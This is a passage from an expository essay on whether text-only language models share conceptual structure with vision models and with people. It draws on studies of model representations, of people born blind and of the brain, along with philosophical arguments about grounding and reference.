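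These neurons formed during training on text alone, which suggests that a language-only model already contains parts that can respond to images once something connects the two. But the connection came from captioned pictures, as the dictionary did in Li and colleagues' experiment, and the test doesn't show that the neurons had anything to do with how dogs look before the map existed. The result is therefore stronger evidence for translation between the models than for a shared concept.

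### The parts that vision models have in common

The corresponding question for vision is whether models trained on pictures develop parts that stand for kinds of thing, such as dogs, or mainly for colours and textures. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) examined 162 vision models using 22,248 pictures, twelve from each of 1,854 object categories. They calculated how similar every pair of pictures is in each model, then broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every picture a number of zero or more. One dimension might give high numbers to animals and another to anything red.

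To find which dimensions recur across models, the study paired each model's 50 dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners, measured as a squared cosine and corrected for chance. The highest score was 0.54, or 64% of the typical agreement between repeated analyses of the same model.

People then looked at the 64 pictures that scored highest on each of 1,059 dimensions and judged what they had in common. They found no interpretable pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped pictures by the kind of thing they show, or by both that and their appearance. The variation in the dimensions' values supports these judgements. Differences between categories account for about 78% of the variation in the most universal tenth of the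 dimensions, while differences within categories account for about 71% in the least universal tenth.

Many of the 162 models learned from human labels and some from captions, so this result does not show that pictures alone produce the concepts people have. One comparison suggests that language is not necessary. Nine models learned from the same collection, some from pictures alone, some with captions and some with both methods, and those trained only to match captions had somewhat less universal dimensions. With so few models, the difference could be chance.

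Human categories still appear to matter. Mahner and colleagues compared networks that had the same design and were trained on the same photographs, but for different tasks. Those that learned to classify objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions, and one that learned to remove noise from pictures had the least universal. The researchers conclude that no single design choice explains universality across the whole collection, but the training task could still have a large effect within this group.

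Neither a model's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted how universal its dimensions were. That fits poorly with Huh and colleagues' finding that more capable vision models resemble one another more, though the two studies measured different things. Mahner and colleagues also found that the universal dimensions contribute no more than the others to a model's overall similarity structure. Two models could therefore share a dimension for animals and still differ in many of the distances between pictures.

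The researchers did not alter a dimension to see whether a model's answers changed, so none of this is a causal test. However, models with more universal dimensions better predicted the activity of cells in the visual cortex of two macaques, with a correlation of 0.74. They also better predicted which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out. When the researchers used only the more universal half of each model's dimensions, they predicted people's choices correctly 42% of the time, against 37% with the other half and 33% by chance. The universal dimensions therefore carry more of what people use to compare objects, but they don't explain most individual choices.

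### Predicting brain activity from text

Language models can also help predict how a brain responds to pictures. Researchers give a model the caption of each picture, fit a map from the model's embeddings to brain activity, and test the map on new pictures. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025) report in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* that embeddings from large language models predict brain representations well for both vision and language.

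Simkova and colleagues had 63 participants judge the similarity of 100 photographs of scenes and, separately, of 100 matching captions. The two sets of judgements were alike, and both predicted activity in much the same network of brain regions while people looked at the photographs. Vision models trained to turn pictures into language-model embeddings explained the judgements better than models trained on categories. The researchers conclude that people have a shared representation that does not depend on whether a scene comes as a picture or as text.

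Prediction of this kind is a form of translation, so it does not show that the model's similarity structure resembles the brain's. Someone who had seen the picture also wrote the caption. If the caption mentions a dog, and a brain region responds to dogs, even a plain list of the objects in each caption would predict part of the response. A successful prediction also does not show that the brain uses the information the way the model does, because nobody changes the brain's activity to test this.

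*Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2026) used RSA, which doesn't need a fitted map, to compare ten models with brain scans of 16 people who were thinking about 180 words, such as "bird". The participants saw each word either with pictures or in sentences. Joint models matched the brain scans better than language-only models in both conditions. Joint models had an advantage with the pictures because the language-only models received just the word. The sentences are a fairer test, but the correlations for them were small, none much above 0.1.

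Further tests traced the advantage to more human-like concepts learned in training, but only for some of the joint models. Newer models that generate text also matched the brain less closely than older models that don't. A model can therefore get better at describing pictures without its representation of a bird becoming more like a person's.

Vision models show a similar limit. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault writes that these models explain only about half the variation in cell activity in high-level visual cortex, a figure that has barely changed in ten years. He also cites experiments by Muzellec and Kar that use brain activity to predict the activity of a network's units. This is harder than predicting the brain from the network, which suggests that networks contain many features with no counterpart in the brain. A model could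 therefore predict very well how a person's visual cortex responds to a dog, even if much of its own representation of the dog has no counterpart there.

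## What people born blind and text-only models know about how things look

The participants in these brain studies could see, so their concept of a dog drew on both sight and language. Researchers can separate the two by studying people born blind. If people born blind know much of what sighted people know about how animals look, that knowledge can be learned without vision. Language-only models have no senses, and researchers have begun to give them tasks similar to those given to blind people.

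### A cube known by touch

In July 1688, the Irish scientist William Molyneux sent the philosopher John Locke a puzzle. A man born blind has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If he gained his sight, could he tell which was which by looking? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem*, Molyneux and Locke both answered no, because the man would not yet have learned how the shapes he knew by touch look. Leibniz and others answered yes, because they thought that the man could work out what the two senses have in common, or that an innate link connects them.

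This is the problem of matching without labelled pairs, with touch in place of text. If the man can reason his way to the answer, he is matching the two senses by structure alone, using features such as corners, which a cube has and a sphere lacks whether they are seen or touched.

In a 2011 study, Richard Held and colleagues tested five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been blind from birth and had just gained sight through surgery. Within two days of the operation, each patient felt or looked at a simple solid shape and then had to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they used touch for both steps and 92% when they used sight for both. When they touched the shape first and then had to find it by sight, they were right 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

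Three of the patients later repeated the test with new shapes and without training in between. This time they were right about 80% of the time, according to Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See*. Two of them repeated it five and seven days after the first test, but the third did so almost five months later, so only two people provide evidence of learning within days.

Critics doubt that the first test measured the right thing. Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, argues that the patients may not yet have seen the shapes well enough. Their 92% score does not rule this out because, as *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* explains, someone can match two views of the same object by a simple feature such as the number of lines, without seeing it as a solid shape. Clarke (2016), in *Investigating what felt shapes look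 like*, argues that even in an improved test, a patient might succeed by reasoning about the shapes instead of recognising them, so a high score would not show that sight and touch are directly linked.

Newborn animals avoid some of these problems because their eyes are healthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2024 experiment with chicks that spent their first days in the dark with either pointed or smooth objects. When the lights came on, they recognised the familiar kind of shape at once. This suggests that chicks, at least, can recognise by sight a kind of shape they have only touched.

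Huh and colleagues expect, based on their Platonic hypothesis, that a newly sighted person could not recognise the shapes immediately but could easily connect them with touch after some visual experience. The person would first need to form a good visual representation of shapes. If it resembled the representation already formed through touch, linking the two would take little more. They cite Held's results in support, so their account explains known data rather than predicting new data.

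The results also have a simpler explanation. Between tests, the patients handled many things they could also see, and each one showed them how the same object felt and looked. They may have learned the connection from these paired examples, whether or not the two representations had similar structures. Testing the hypothesis would require people who gained experience of seeing without touching what they saw, and Held's team left open whether the connection would form under those conditions. The evidence from chicks doesn't support the hypothesis either, because a link that works at first sight is more likely to be innate than to result from two learned representations becoming alike.

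Huh and colleagues also note that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. If blind people learn about appearance mainly through touch and language, they should know more about shapes than colours.

### Thirty animals on cards

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested this with 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people, 20 in the laboratory and 35 online. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles three times, by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put them in the same pile. They then compared the blind group's shares with the sighted group's by Spearman's correlation, thus applying RSA to two groups of people instead of two models.

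The first three rows of the table give correlations. The last row gives an index of how easily sighted people could put each dimension into words. The index is higher when they used fewer words for their piles and agreed more on the words.

| | Shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind group with sighted group | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Average sighted person with sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
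| Average blind person with sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Ease of description | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The second row is a ceiling, like the score between two models of the same kind. The average blind participant reached about three quarters of that ceiling for shape, but less than a quarter for colour. For shape, the difference between blind and sighted individuals was small enough to be due to chance. For colour, every blind participant differed from the sighted group. Sighted people made piles of white, pink, black or grey animals, but the blind participants made no such piles.

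Blind and sighted participants agreed on animals' shape and texture mostly at a coarse level. Both groups separated birds, sea animals and four-legged land animals, but only the sighted group also separated gorillas, bears, pandas and sloths from other land animals such as pigs and sheep. When ordering animals by size, both groups placed elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only sighted people consistently judged bears to be larger than cows. Vision and language models similarly agree more on broad groups than on an animal's closest neighbours.

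*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* also found that blind and sighted people share much of their knowledge of objects but differ most on animals. This may be because few people get to touch an elephant or a shark. Blind people can touch dogs, so the gap for dogs is probably smaller.

### Remembering descriptions or working it out

Kim and colleagues found that blind and sighted people agreed most about the shape of animals and least about their colour. This does not fit the idea that blind people learn how animals look by remembering what sighted people say, such as that elephants are grey. Kim and colleagues reasoned that people who learned this way would know most about whatever is easiest to describe. That was colour, which sighted participants usually described in one or two words, while their descriptions of shape were long and varied from person to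 person.

The researchers conclude that blind people mainly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird, and that birds have wings and feathers, can infer much about how a robin looks. Colour is harder to infer this way, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

The participants' errors support this explanation. In one task, they had to pick the animal whose shape differed most from the other two. Given a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, 65% of sighted people picked the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs. Among blind people, 63% picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. In another task, half of the blind participants answered that hippos have fur and 30% that elephants do, which is what someone would infer from knowing that both are mammals. More than 95% of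 sighted people answered that both have skin.

The inference sometimes led to a better answer than sight did. Sharks have scales, which follows from their being fish, but the scales are too fine to see easily. Of the blind participants, 55% answered that sharks have scales, compared with 20% of sighted participants.

Nobody is likely to have told the blind participants that hippos have fur, so repetition can't explain these answers. The argument from colour is weaker, because people don't necessarily mention what is easy to describe. Sighted people, for example, seldom need to tell each other that a crow is black. Kim and colleagues considered this possibility but knew of no evidence for it. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, replied that what sighted people say is little help in learning animals'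 typical colours. If they are right, blind people may remember descriptions well but rarely hear any that mention an animal's colour.

### How many colours are in a fairy-tale book?

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) looked for inference about an aspect of colour that people can predict: how many colours an object is likely to have. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people about 60 objects, which formed pairs with the same shape but different purposes, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. Colours help a fairy-tale book hold a child's attention but add little to a manual.

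Blind and sighted participants both estimated more colours for objects that benefit from them, and the size of this effect did not differ between the groups. Their estimates closely followed other people's ratings of how useful colours would be, with correlations of 0.84 for sighted people and 0.82 for blind people. Blind participants often explained their answers by what the object's maker would want, while sighted participants could also mention books they owned.

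The researchers asked a text-only version of GPT-4 the same questions. The first row gives the average correlation between individuals' estimates and those of the sighted reference group or GPT-4. The second compares how many more colours each group gave, on average, to one object in each pair than to the other.

| | Sighted with sighted | Blind with sighted | GPT-4 with blind | GPT-4 with sighted |
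|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Difference within each pair | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

GPT-4 also gave more colours to objects that benefit from them, so text contains a lot of information about how colourful things are. Within the pairs, its answers resembled those of blind people more than those of sighted people. Hauptman and colleagues infer that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways, but they do not determine whether GPT-4 reasons about purposes or draws on many remembered descriptions. With only 30 pairs, the correlations in the second row are rough estimates, and the gap between 0.60 and 0.23 may be partly due to chance.

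GPT-4's explanations don't show whether it reasoned out its answers or recalled them. When asked about instruction manuals, it began its answer with "Most I've seen". A system that has never seen a manual can produce this phrase because people write it, so its explanation of an answer is poor evidence of how it reached that answer.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4 is a language-only model. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text, but OpenAI also developed GPT-4 to process images, and Huh and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that training jointly with images improved performance on language tasks. Some of what this version learned about colour could therefore have come from images.

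### Rating words by the senses

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison that covers many senses. They compared models with people on about 4,442 words, using human ratings from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Some ratings concern how pleasant or concrete a word's meaning is. Others concern how much people experience the thing through each sense, or how much they use parts of the body to act on it. People might rate "dog" high for sight, hearing and touch, and give some weight to the hands, which they use to stroke the dog and hold the lead.

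The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, according to PolyU (2025), the Hong Kong university whose researchers led the study. Their ratings agreed most with people's on questions that don't involve the senses or movement, less on questions about the senses, and least on questions about actions. Models also trained on images gave ratings closer to people's on the dimensions related to vision. These models may also differ from the others in size and age, but a general improvement would not by itself explain a gain specifically on visual dimensions.

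This fits the idea that text leaves out much of what bodies do. People who write about walking a dog rarely describe the pull of the lead on the arm, because their readers already know it. Pictures don't record the pull either, so adding images probably wouldn't close the gap for actions.

Asking a model for ratings tests how well it can estimate what people experience. It doesn't show how the model arranges dogs among other animals, or whether the model uses sensory information when nobody asks for it. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which blind people who knew that bananas are yellow still gave colour less weight than sighted people did when judging how similar objects are. A model could likewise rate "dog" as people do but make little use of that information elsewhere. It could also give poor ratings but contain information about appearance that a different task would reveal.

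### Drawing with code

A language-only model does not produce pixels, but it can write a program that draws. To draw a dog, the program might use a large ellipse for the body, a circle for the head and four thin rectangles for the legs. The program has to specify the size and position of each shape, which requires more than repeating that a dog has four legs.

In 2024, Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues used programs that draw pictures to examine what models trained only on text know about appearance. Huh and colleagues write that Sharma's team found rich knowledge of visual structure, while Hauptman and colleagues describe the result more modestly, as drawings of approximate object shapes. Sharma's team also trained a vision model entirely on the programs' pictures, and it learned decent representations of images.

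The drawings are good evidence that a model can turn what it learned from text into a spatial layout. But that text often includes computer code, and people who write drawing programs usually look at the result and correct it. Part of a model's knowledge of where a dog's legs go could therefore come from what programmers saw, just as part of it could come from what caption writers saw. The vision model's success is weaker evidence about dogs in particular, because pictures full of edges, curves and overlapping shapes can teach a vision model useful features even if the dogs in them are hard to recognise.

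### Asking a model to imagine seeing

Most comparisons of language and vision models use the language model's embedding from a single pass over a caption. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) tested whether a text-only model's representations become more similar to a vision model's when it first writes about what the caption describes. They used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and the 1,024 Wikipedia captions from the original test of the Platonic hypothesis. Each model continued every caption for 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the researchers averaged its internal states over this continuation. They compared these averages with DINOv2's embeddings using the mutual nearest-neighbour score.

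Continuing the caption raised the score even without special instructions. An instruction to imagine seeing what the caption describes raised the score further for the 32-billion-parameter model and lowered agreement with a model trained on sounds. An instruction to imagine hearing it had the opposite effect. The instructions had a clearer effect in larger models.

One caption describes nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Without an instruction, Qwen3 wrote mainly about where people eat the dish, and the resulting embedding's neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to imagine seeing the dish, the model wrote about rice, egg, shrimp and vegetables, and the neighbours were other dishes, such as filled pancakes and spaghetti. These were closer to DINOv2's neighbours for the photograph.

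Adding the instruction lowered the score when the model only processed the caption, so the gain depends on the text that the model goes on to write. Agreement fell when the researchers had the sensory words in that text replaced with neutral ones while keeping the events the same. Visual words help only if they fit the subject, since agreement also fell when the researchers added ten random visual words to each caption.

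Earlier experiments had raised agreement by giving language models longer captions, but the people or models that wrote those captions had access to the picture. Qwen3 did not, so the details it added had to come from the original caption and what it had learned from text. Blind people similarly infer an animal's appearance from its kind. The limit is similar too, because a model can fill in what a dog usually looks like but not the markings of the dog in a particular photograph.

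The details can also be wrong. Given a caption about a map of Suess, a feature on Mars, and an instruction to imagine seeing it, Qwen3 generated speculation about Narnia and Dr. Seuss. The resulting embedding shared fewer neighbours with DINOv2's than the one produced without the instruction. Very long continuations also lowered agreement, as the text drifted from the subject.

A model given this instruction seems to follow a request to write about appearance, and its internal states then reflect what it has written. Wang and colleagues write that the model behaves as if its input rested on perceptual evidence, but their own tests support the plainer description. The instruction "describe" could raise agreement more than "imagine" did, and a sentence such as "they imagined seeing" worked much less well than a direct instruction. These results are evidence of visual knowledge learned from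 text, but they don't require anything like a mental image.

Asking a language model to imagine seeing a scene had a small practical benefit. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions written by a joint model, this instruction raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 67.1%.

### A life among dogs

Blind people and text-only models both lack sight, but a blind person can stroke a dog, hear it bark and feel it pull on the lead. Kim and colleagues mention Kelli, a blind four-year-old in a study from the 1980s, who knew that her dog was golden and that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. She knew which animal the word "golden" described, whereas a text-only model is trained on many sentences about golden dogs without any contact with the animals themselves.

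Touch may also explain part of what blind people know about animals they have never touched. Locke thought a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description, but not its colour, because touch has already taught them what words for shapes mean. Kim and colleagues say they cannot fully rule this out as a reason for the better agreement on shape. If Locke was right, the high correlation for shape depends on a sense that text-only models don't have, so it doesn't show that they could learn as much from words alone. A direct test would be to have a text-only model sort the same thirty animals by shape, texture and colour, and compare its piles with those of both groups.

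A model also has an advantage over any person because it learns from far more text than anyone could read or hear. Hauptman and colleagues report that GPT-4 gives brown as the colour of aardvarks and pink as the colour of axolotls, a kind of salamander. In an earlier study they cite, only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white. Smaller language models do less well and sometimes give green as the colour of bananas, possibly because people are more likely to mention a banana's colour when it is unusual. Blind people therefore differ most from sighted people on colour, while a large language model can do well on it by recalling stated facts. Because blind people and language models lack different parts of a sighted person's concept, the success of one is limited evidence about the other.

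## Whether matching structure makes a word refer to dogs

A text-only model can write true statements about dogs only if its word "dog" is about dogs, a relation that philosophers call reference. Some researchers think that sharing a similarity structure with a vision model is enough to establish this relation.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) recount a thought experiment that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad published in 1990. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. The entry for "dog" leads only to other entries, never to a dog. He called this the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how a computer's symbols could mean something in themselves and not only to the people who read them. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models face the same problem, although they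 compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols.

Harnad's own solution was to connect symbols to sensory representations, which he hoped neural networks would supply. Joining a language model to a vision model looks like a step in that direction. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that it connects one representation to another and leaves open how either is about anything. They separate five things that researchers call grounding, with "dog" as the example:

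| Kind of grounding | What it connects the representation of "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory representations, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs |

Only referential grounding reaches the animals.

### From shared structure to reference

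Li and colleagues draw a conclusion about reference from their dictionary experiment. They write that if language and vision models have similar structures, a simple linear map is enough "to establish reference", and that some referential meaning therefore emerges from training on text alone. They don't set the argument out in steps, but it seems to need these:

- A language-only model's embeddings have the same similarity structure as a vision model's.
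- The vision model's embeddings of dog photographs are about dogs.
- Embeddings with the same structure are about the same things.
- The language-only model's embedding of "dog" is therefore about dogs.

The experiments only partly support the claim of shared structure, because the two kinds of model match much better on broad categories than on exact words. If structure alone determined what a word refers to, a match this rough would leave the reference imprecise, and "spaniel" might refer to spaniels, to terriers or to small dogs in general.

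The role of the map is also unclear. Fitting a rotation changes nothing inside the language model. If the map establishes reference, then the combined system of two models and a map refers to dogs, but the language model alone still does not. If the language model already referred to dogs, the map only helps researchers notice this, and something else must explain why the model refers to them.

### Dogs, or patterns in photographs

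*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) uses an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor to explain why we shouldn't assume that a vision model's embedding of a dog photograph is about dogs. If a brain state were about whatever causes it, a state caused by a dog would also be about the light the dog reflects and the image that light forms on the retina. A horse in poor light may also trigger the same state. The state would then be about "dogs or horses in poor light", and a person who took the horse for a dog would have made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

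A vision-only model has the same difficulty. A camera causally links the dog to a grid of pixel values, but training checks the model only against those values. MAE succeeds when it restores the hidden patches of a picture. It would succeed just as well if the picture showed a lifelike statue of a dog, so its task doesn't count mistaking the statue for a dog as an error.

A classifier such as ResNet152 has a better claim to be about dogs. People labelled its photographs, and a label is correct only if the photograph shows that kind of thing, so training corrected the model whenever it mistook a wolf for a dog. But this standard of correctness comes from people's words. This is a difficulty for the argument from structure, because MAE learned without labels and so gives the cleanest evidence of agreement, yet it has the weakest claim to be about dogs.

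Richer data would not necessarily make a model's word "dog" refer to dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything that millions of people perceive and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The model would connect the word "dog" with the look of dogs, their barking and the feel of their fur, but it would still have only records of other people's contact with dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that such recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but regard this as a difference of degree.

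A defender of the argument can reply that real dogs caused most of the photographs, and that the photographs would look different if dogs did. But text also depends on real dogs, since people write that dogs bark because dogs bark. If a causal connection through a camera can make an embedding about dogs, it is hard to see why a connection through a person who sees and hears dogs and writes about them could not. The language-only model's embedding would then be about dogs because of its own connection to them, not because it resembles the vision model's embedding.

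### Any four things can have the same structure

Inferring that two representations are about the same thing because they share a structure faces an objection first raised against Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would amount to knowing almost nothing.

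Newman defines two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that a relation holds between two members of the first exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the second. His example is a group of people, some of whom know each other, and a drawing with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, although its dots and lines do not resemble people or their relationships.

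Newman then points out that any collection with the right number of members can have any structure. A relation in Russell's sense can be just a list of pairs, and anyone can write a list that produces the desired pattern. Saying that some relation gives the world a certain structure therefore tells us only how many things the world contains. According to *Is Structure Not Enough*, only the number of things would then be left to discover by observation.

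To see the problem, suppose a language model places the words "dog", "wolf", "cat" and "car" at the invented distances below. On the usual reading, each word has its ordinary meaning. On a scrambled reading, "dog" refers to cars, "wolf" to dogs, "cat" to wolves and "car" to cats.

| Pair of words | Distance in the model | Usual reading | Scrambled reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", "wolf" | 2 | dogs and wolves | cars and dogs |
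| "dog", "cat" | 3 | dogs and cats | cars and wolves |
| "wolf", "cat" | 4 | wolves and cats | dogs and wolves |
| "dog", "car" | 9 | dogs and cars | cars and cats |
| "wolf", "car" | 9 | wolves and cars | dogs and cats |
| "cat", "car" | 9 | cats and cars | wolves and cats |

We can define the "skew distance" between two kinds of thing as the number beside them in the scrambled column. The skew distance is then 2 between cars and dogs, and 9 between cats and each of the other kinds. By this measure, the scrambled reading fits the world perfectly. We can define a distance in the same way for any of the 24 ways of pairing the four words with the four kinds of thing. If reference required only that some relation in the world match the model's structure, "dog" would refer to cars as much as to dogs.

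Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this objection to the first version of Li and colleagues' study. They argue that matches of structure are too easy to find for a match alone to create reference, although it can contribute if other conditions hold. They allow a possible exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning, unlike that of "dog", may consist entirely in their relations to other expressions.

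The objection does not make Li and colleagues' finding trivial. The distances within each model were fixed before they looked for a match, and the match disappeared when they shuffled the words. Newman himself accepted that structure is informative when it comes from "a given, definite, relation". The problem arises in going from the two models to the world. A vision model has a definite relation among its own embeddings, but something has to make that relation stand for a relation among animals, and another appeal to matching structure would meet the same objection.

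### A planet without dogs

The natural reply is that skew distance shouldn't count, because dogs and wolves really do look alike and share recent ancestors, while only a list drawn up for the purpose connects dogs with cars. Newman anticipated this reply, that only "real" relations matter. With this restriction, most scrambled readings no longer fit.

More than one assignment of words to things may still fit, however. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 small grids made of text characters, with a few examples of how words such as "left" or "north" applied to them. GPT-3 could then use related words that the examples had not covered, even when the researchers had rotated the grids. The model's words for directions are therefore arranged much as directions are, but this arrangement fits more than one assignment of words to directions, so the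 examples had to show which way was north.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, retold in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023), poses a harder problem. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers has the chemical composition XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both use the word "water" in the same way and believe the same things about it. Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

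The case can be adapted to animals. Suppose people on Twin Earth keep animals that look and behave exactly like dogs but share no ancestors with any animal on Earth. These animals are related to Twin Earth's "wolves" just as dogs are related to wolves here. People there call them "dogs", photograph them on lawns and write the same sentences about them that we write about dogs. Language and vision models trained on Twin Earth would end up with the same numbers as ours and would match each other equally well. The relations among the animals themselves would also form the same pattern. But a biologist from Earth could truthfully report that Twin Earth has no dogs.

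Both kinds of animal fill the same place in the structure, so the structure cannot determine which of them the word refers to. One could say that structure picks out only a role, roughly that of a barking animal that lives with people. Finding that role from text alone would be a considerable achievement, and it may be all a captioning system needs. But a role is not enough for reference as Putnam understands it, because on his account people can discover that something like a dog in every visible way is not a dog.

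### Structure that a model uses

The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposes another restriction, that a relation counts only if the system uses it. As Coelho Mollo and Millière explain, smoke carries information about fire, but it represents fire only for a system that uses it to find out about fires. In the same way, a model's structure could help to represent animals if the model relied on the match between its structure and theirs.

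Suppose a model has learned that wolves can catch rabies, and it extends this to dogs but not to cars because "dog" lies close to "wolf". Suppose also that the inference is right because dogs really are biologically similar to wolves. The short distance in the model then stands in for a real similarity. Skew distance has no such role, since none of the model's successes depends on a special connection between cars and dogs. This is a better answer to Newman than a general preference for natural relations, because it ties the choice of relation to the system itself. But it doesn't by itself distinguish dogs from their twins, since the same inferences would succeed for the twins.

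Few experiments with language and vision models test for this kind of use. Li and colleagues say they "dial back from function" to study structure. They compare averaged embeddings, which they calculate themselves and the model never uses. Murphy and Brostow came closer by changing models' internal states, but they measured success by the word or category the model produced. They did not test whether a model answers questions about animals correctly because its internal relations match the relations among animals.

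Landau and Keren apply this demand to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They object to treating agreement between models as evidence that the models represent the structure of reality, though they accept engineers' use of "representation" for any useful internal encoding. A high agreement score shows that two models organise their inputs in similar ways, but it doesn't explain why an internal state should be about dogs rather than something that correlates with them, such as the typical look of a dog photograph. To justify the stronger claim, researchers would have to identify the states that carry content, show how these states contribute to success and failure in particular tasks, and trace which later parts of the model use them. Landau and Keren doubt that it makes sense to ask what a model represents apart from any task.

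Their criticism is right about the strong reading of the hypothesis but less effective against the weaker reading, which they acknowledge, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. In support, they treat the finding of Gröger and colleagues, that some measures of agreement rise by chance as models grow, as a practical consequence of the disjunction problem. This is doubtful, because correcting for chance shows whether two models agree at all. Even a perfect corrected score would not settle whether a state is about dogs alone or about both dogs and badly lit horses.

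### The history of a word

The word "dog" has the same place in the structure on Earth and Twin Earth, but it comes from contact with different animals. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a word's history of contact largely determines what it refers to, and that this may be as true of a language model's words as of a person's.

They begin with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to resemble the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" but have no meaning. Then a student called Luke sends the same sentence in a text message. He has just come across the name of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano in a short article that wrongly credited him with Kurt Gödel's proof, so his one substantial belief about Peano actually fits Gödel. Even so, Luke has made a false claim about Peano. His word refers to Peano because he picked it up from people whose use of it traces back to Peano.

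In other cases, people rely on experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech says something false if they point to an elm and call it a beech. Their word "beech" still refers to beeches, partly because they defer to people who know trees.

Language models are trained on text written by people whose word "dog" traces back to dogs. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's word could therefore refer to dogs even if the model could never recognise one. They reject the idea that a language model receives only the forms of words, because those forms have histories, whether or not the model has access to those histories. They ask only whether the relation between words and the world exists, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn it.

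On this account, similarity structure is almost irrelevant to reference. In Li and colleagues' experiments, OPT-30B matched vision models far better than BERT-Tiny did, but both learned from text with the same kind of history. If that history is enough for a word to refer, "dog" refers to dogs in both models. The account also applies to the words a model produces, and Mandelkern and Linzen set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them, so it does not directly support a claim about embeddings.

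History may not be enough, though. Like the ants' tracks, a model's output might lack the right history if the model isn't a member of the community that uses the word. Mandelkern and Linzen consider whether models can be members the central question, and leave it open. One view is that a speaker must intend, however vaguely, to use a word as others do. They reply that young children refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community, and warn against setting a higher standard for machines.

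*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that their conclusion, that reference doesn't require intentions, does not follow directly from the examples. A person can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about what it is like. Luke knows almost nothing about Peano, but he still intends to talk about him, so the example shows only that reference requires very little knowledge.

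The same doubt applies to Mandelkern and Linzen's closing example. Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends his replies. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", and it seems natural to say that his words refer to things outside. He is isolated much as a text-only model is. But Izzy is a person who wants to get out, so readers may think his words refer to things because of what he wants and intends, as well as where he learned them.

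Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also starts from the idea that facts outside a speaker's mind determine what words refer to, but it allows for several mechanisms, including some that nobody has yet identified. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Cappelen and Dever think the standard accounts are too closely modelled on humans to apply to language models without changes. A model's word "dog" might then refer to dogs through a different mechanism from a person's. This makes it easier to allow that the model's word refers to dogs, but harder to test whether it does until someone identifies the mechanism.

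### Being wrong about dogs

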